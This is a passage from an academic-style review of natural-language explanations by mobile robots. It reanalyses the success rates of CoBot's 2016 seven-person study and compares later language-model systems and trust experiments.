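With a large language model, the robot no longer needs a fixed set of labels. The closest recent counterpart to the 2016 dialog is in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026). A robot arm and a person inspected metal cases together 18 times. A program compared all 153 pairs of runs and used a structured database to write an accurate but clumsy account of the differences. A language model then rewrote the account in plainer English, and shortened it when the user said, "Make the explanation shorter."

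The researchers tested that request on all 153 pairs, at three levels of detail in the original account:

| Level of detail | Words before the request | Words after | Similarity to the source before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 110.4 | 63.4 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 120.7 | 61.0 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The longer accounts shrank by 43 and 49 percent and remained about as easy to read. CoBot's labels could not provide a reduction of this size, to about half the original length instead of to a bare minimum.

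The similarity score is a weak check on accuracy because it compares only how often words occur in the two texts. An account that swapped the durations of the two runs would get the same score. The researchers' own example shows a smaller loss, in which the shortened version still calls one run typical but omits the first version's statement that the other was atypical. The user asked for fewer words but could not choose which fact to leave out.

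Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also found that one initial account, before any request to shorten it, ran to 941 words and was nearly unreadable. Replies took 10 to 20 seconds, which is slow for a conversation. The researchers did not test the system with users, and they used the same sentence for every request, so the results do not show how well the model would handle the vague or mixed requests that the 2016 classifier had trouble with.

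Other researchers want the robot to choose the level of detail without being asked. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) argue that stating preferences is a burden and that people state them inconsistently. Their system chooses the tone, detail and format of an explanation by estimating the user's attention and understanding, with optional feedback from the user.

Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, have the robot decide how much to explain based on what it has already explained to the person. The robot keeps a list of these points and estimates the probability that the person still remembers each one as P = e^(−λt), where t is the time since the explanation and λ sets how fast the person forgets. A language model first writes a full explanation. If the list contains something related, a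 second language model call shortens the explanation to account for it.

They simulated 140 conversations per condition with a hospital robot and a kitchen robot. At their preferred setting, the robot's new explanation of a topic it had explained a week earlier was 39 percent shorter than one for a newcomer. On topics the person had never asked about, it was only 2.5 percent shorter. Versions that wrote and shortened the explanation in a single call cut explanations of new topics by 26 to 32 percent, leaving out things the person had not yet heard. Even the better version found only about half of the relevant points on its list.

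Guessing which account a person wants suits the first account, where CoBot used the same default for everyone. It is a poor replacement for refinement, because a person who gets the wrong account still needs a way to say so.

### Free text or templates

A language model can handle requests that no one planned for, such as a request to halve the length but keep the office numbers. It can also choose the level of detail itself. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024) stores the robot's past as a tree of summaries, and a language model opens only the branches that seem relevant to the question. RONAR, the system in *I Can Tell What I am Doing*, gives the model its earlier narrations to avoid repetition. In a study, 24 participants rated RONAR's narrations 4.50 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.13 for narrations that a language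 model produced directly from the raw sensor data.

The drawback of using a language model is less control over the facts. A template with a missing fact leaves a visible gap, as in "on floor", whereas a language model may fill the gap with a plausible number, which is worse for someone who relies on the account. The tree-search system has a prompt that forces an answer when the model runs out of steps, even if it hasn't found the necessary information. The RONAR paper also lists delay and cost as limitations.

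The two methods can be combined. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a question about a plan into a question type and its arguments, or reports that nothing matches. Conventional planning software computes the answer, and a language model puts it into words. For CoBot, a language model could read the request and return all three settings and the name of the place, and the 2016 program could write the account from its templates. This would remove the limits of the six labels, and every fact would still come from the map, but the robot could still describe only what its templates cover.

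Interpreting requests more accurately does not help people who don't know what to ask. In a pilot study, Fouilhé and colleagues found that people without special training often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range of them, so they added a component that suggests questions. CoBot's users had no such component, and those who had never heard of the verbalization space had little reason to guess that the robot could describe its route in coordinates.

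## What the seven-person study found

The survey tested the classifier on typed sentences, with no robot replying. Perera and colleagues then tested the whole system with seven people, who asked for changes to CoBot's accounts and judged the replies.

### The design

The researchers introduced each participant to CoBot, explained the verbalization space and its three axes, and said that the study would evaluate how well the robot could explain its path. They then gave the participant an account generated from a random point in the space and asked them to request a change in one direction along one axis, such as lower specificity. The participant phrased the request in their own words, the classifier labeled it, and the robot gave a new account. The participant then said whether the new account matched, almost matched or did not match what they expected.

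The seven participants each did this for four routes, making three requests per route, one for each axis. That gave 84 exchanges, each made up of one request and the robot's new account in reply.

Unlike most people who would meet the robot, these participants knew from the briefing about the axes and which change to ask for.

### The results

Perera and colleagues sorted the exchanges by the participant's verdict and by whether the classifier had chosen the label that the instruction called for:

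| | Match | Almost match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 32 | 6 | 8 | 46 |
| Incorrect label | 8 | 6 | 24 | 38 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | 32 | 84 |

The classifier chose the correct label in 46 of 84 exchanges, or 54.76 percent. Random guessing among six labels would have got about 14 right.

When the label was correct, participants said that the new account matched or almost matched their expectations in 38 of 46 exchanges (82.6 percent). When it was incorrect, they reported a match in 8 of 38 (21.05 percent). The paper gives both percentages, but only the first includes "almost match". Counting only full matches, the rate was 69.6 percent with correct labels and 21.1 percent with incorrect ones. Including "almost match", the rates were 82.6 and 36.8 percent. The large gap on both measures is the paper's best evidence that the axes correspond to differences people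 notice, because changing the right setting usually produced roughly the account they had in mind.

The paper does not explain the eight exchanges in which the label was correct but the participant still rejected the account. Some of the new accounts may have been identical to the old ones. For example, a participant who heard a Summary of a single-floor route and asked for something shorter would have got the same account again as a General Picture. Others may have changed too much, if a request for slightly less detail removed nearly all of it.

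If participants had reacted as they did in the 46 exchanges, a perfect classifier would have raised the share of accounts that matched or almost matched from 62 percent to about 83 percent. The remaining 17 percent would need changes to the accounts themselves. This rough estimate may be optimistic, since the requests that the classifier labeled correctly were probably the clearer ones.

### Four ways to count a success

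Perera and colleagues conclude that the dialog provided "a correct verbalization in 64.28% of the cases", or 54 exchanges. They count all 46 exchanges with a correct label, including the eight in which participants rejected the account and the six in which it almost matched. They also count the eight exchanges in which the label was incorrect but the participant reported a match. They leave out the six in which the account almost matched after an incorrect label.

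| What counts as a success | Exchanges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The label was correct | 46 | 54.8% |
| The label was correct, or the participant reported a match | 54 | 64.3% |
| The participant reported a match | 40 | 47.6% |
| The participant reported a match or near match | 52 | 61.9% |

The system is meant to give people the account they want, so the participants' judgment is the better test. They judged the robot fully successful in a little less than half of the exchanges and at least approximately successful in about three out of five.

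### "Tell me about your whole path"

Perera and colleagues were surprised that an incorrect label could lead to a match. When they looked at those exchanges more closely, they found that participants had confused the axes or directions in the instructions. One participant had an account that covered only the area around an elevator and was instructed to ask for lower specificity, meaning a shorter description. The participant said, "Tell me about your whole path." The classifier labeled this low locality, the robot described the entire route, and the participant said the account matched.

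The classifier labeled that sentence correctly, but the study counted it as an error because the correct label came from the instruction, as in the survey. The 54.76 percent figure therefore reflects both how well participants turned an instruction into a request and how well the classifier interpreted the request. If all eight matches after an incorrect label happened this way, the classifier interpreted at least 54 of the 84 requests correctly. The 64.28 percent figure is better used as an estimate of how often the robot interpreted requests correctly. But the paper describes only one of the eight in detail, and some participants may have judged leniently.

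Some participants mixed up the three axes even though they had just heard them explained. Someone could easily confuse locality with specificity, because asking for the whole route and asking for more detail both produce a longer account. People who have had no explanation may not think in terms of three separate settings.

### Why accuracy fell

On the survey sentences, the best classifier was right about 73 percent of the time, nearly 19 percentage points more than in the study. Perera and colleagues don't say which classifier the study used, but this can explain little of the drop, because even the weakest one they reported scored 69 percent on the survey. They mention only that the training data was still limited. The other possible reasons are conjecture:

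- Misread instructions account for some of the errors. Counting the eight matches after an incorrect label as correct would close about half of the gap.
- The participants may have used different words. Someone who has just learned about specificity and abstraction might say "be less specific" or "more abstract", and these phrases were probably rare in the survey.
- All 84 requests were revisions, whereas half of the survey sentences were opening requests. A revision can be as short as "less than that", which gives a classifier that counts words very little to work with.
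- The starting accounts came from random points, including the middle levels, which the survey left out.
- The survey score was probably somewhat too high to begin with.

A breakdown by axis would help to separate these explanations. If most of the errors were on abstraction, for example, the technical vocabulary would be a likely cause. Errors spread evenly over the axes would instead suggest that the short revisions were the cause. Each axis had 28 exchanges, but the paper gives only the combined results.

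### How much seven people can show

Chance could also explain part of the drop. If the 84 exchanges were independent, a rough 95 percent interval for the classifier's accuracy would be

0.548 ± 1.96 × √(0.548 × 0.452 / 84),

or 44 to 65 percent. The survey's 73 percent is well outside that range.

But the exchanges are not independent, because each participant made 12 of them and people tend to reuse their own phrases. If a participant said "tell me less" on all four routes and the classifier misclassified it each time, that one phrase would cause four errors and lower the accuracy by almost five points.

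The usual correction multiplies the interval's width by √(1 + 11r), where r is the correlation between the results of two requests by the same person and 11 is the number of other requests that person made. The paper gives no results for individual participants, so r is unknown. If it were 0.1, the interval would run from 39 to 70 percent, and if it were 0.2, from 36 to 74 percent, which includes the survey score. These ranges are approximate with so few people. The study shows that the classifier does much better than guessing on new requests, but we can't tell from it how far accuracy fell.

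### Understanding, trust and time

The participants judged whether an account was the kind they had asked for. They did not have to show that they understood the route, and an account of the wrong route could have received the same judgment if it had the right length and vocabulary.

Other studies have tested understanding by asking questions with a correct answer. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), participants saw a picture of a warehouse and read a robot's plan one action at a time. After each action, they guessed which of three goals the robot was pursuing or said they did not know. The researchers compared how well people predicted the goal when the robot disclosed its actions in different orders. A similar test for CoBot could have asked people to trace the route on a floor plan after hearing an account of it.

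The seven-person study had no comparison condition. Having some participants change the settings from a menu, for instance, would have shown how much the language classifier helped or hindered. Some of the same researchers had already used a comparison in *Enhancing Human Understanding of a Mobile Robot's State and Actions using Expressive Lights* (Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso, 2016). Online participants watched videos of CoBot in nine situations, such as facing an obstacle or needing help. Half saw the robot with its signal lights on and half with them off. Those who saw the lights understood significantly better what the robot was doing.

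The study also did not measure how much time the dialog saves over reading the log files. This would be the most relevant test for a developer, and it would be easy to run. Researchers could ask participants when the robot reached the elevator and compare how long they take to find out from the log and from the dialog.

Trust is the study's largest omission, given the purpose of the work. Selvaraj begins the 2017 thesis by naming "making robots more trustable" as its aim, and Veloso's grant proposal made a similar argument. Perera and colleagues cite evidence that automatic explanations increase trust, but it comes from a study of software that helps doctors make decisions. In 2020, Rosenthal and Carter wrote in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* that researchers had still done little to find out how explanations affect trust in mobile robots.

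### Rosenthal's later experiments

Rosenthal and Carter ran an experiment in which sixty people played the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a grid map beside them. The participants pressed a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square. Half of them heard that the robot "is programmed to avoid" those squares. The researchers reasoned that people who trust a robot watch it less, so better play would be a sign of trust.

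Each participant saw three maps. On the first two, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost the game less often than those who hadn't. By the third map the difference had disappeared. People reported the robot's errors equally quickly with and without the explanation, so the extra attention to the game did not make them worse at supervising the robot.

The study found no overall benefit across the three maps, and the differences on individual maps were not quite significant. All participants saw the maps in the same order, so it is impossible to tell whether the results on the last map reflect growing familiarity with the robot or something particular about that map.

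The explanation had no clear effect on questionnaire ratings of trust. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that questionnaires miss subtle changes. However, the same questionnaires showed a clear drop in trust and perceived dependability after the robot made errors. The explanation may have changed where people looked without changing how much they trusted the robot.

When researchers measure trust also matters. Hunt (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, so measuring trust only at that point would have shown no benefit from explaining. Trust later recovered better when the robot had given an explanation.

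The experiment closest to the 2016 work compared different ways of describing a route. In *The Impact of Route Descriptions on Human Expectations for Robot Navigation*, Rosenthal, Vichivanives and Carter (2022) gave participants a description of a robot's path and measured how well they could predict it. The researchers also measured how much attention participants paid to the robot while doing their own task of tracking moving dots, and asked them to rate how predictable and trustworthy the robot was.

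The descriptions significantly affected how well people predicted the path. Rosenthal, Vichivanives and Carter found that people were best freed from watching the robot by concise descriptions that they didn't have to transform mentally. Map coordinates probably require this transformation, since the reader has to work out where each point is, and "left" and "right" may also require it for someone facing the robot. Room names require less, but only from people who know the building.

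This result supports the idea behind the verbalization space, that the form of an account matters. It also exposes a weakness in letting people choose the form, because a participant in the 2016 study could ask for a Detailed Narrative, receive it and report a match, even if a shorter account would have made it clearer where the robot had been.
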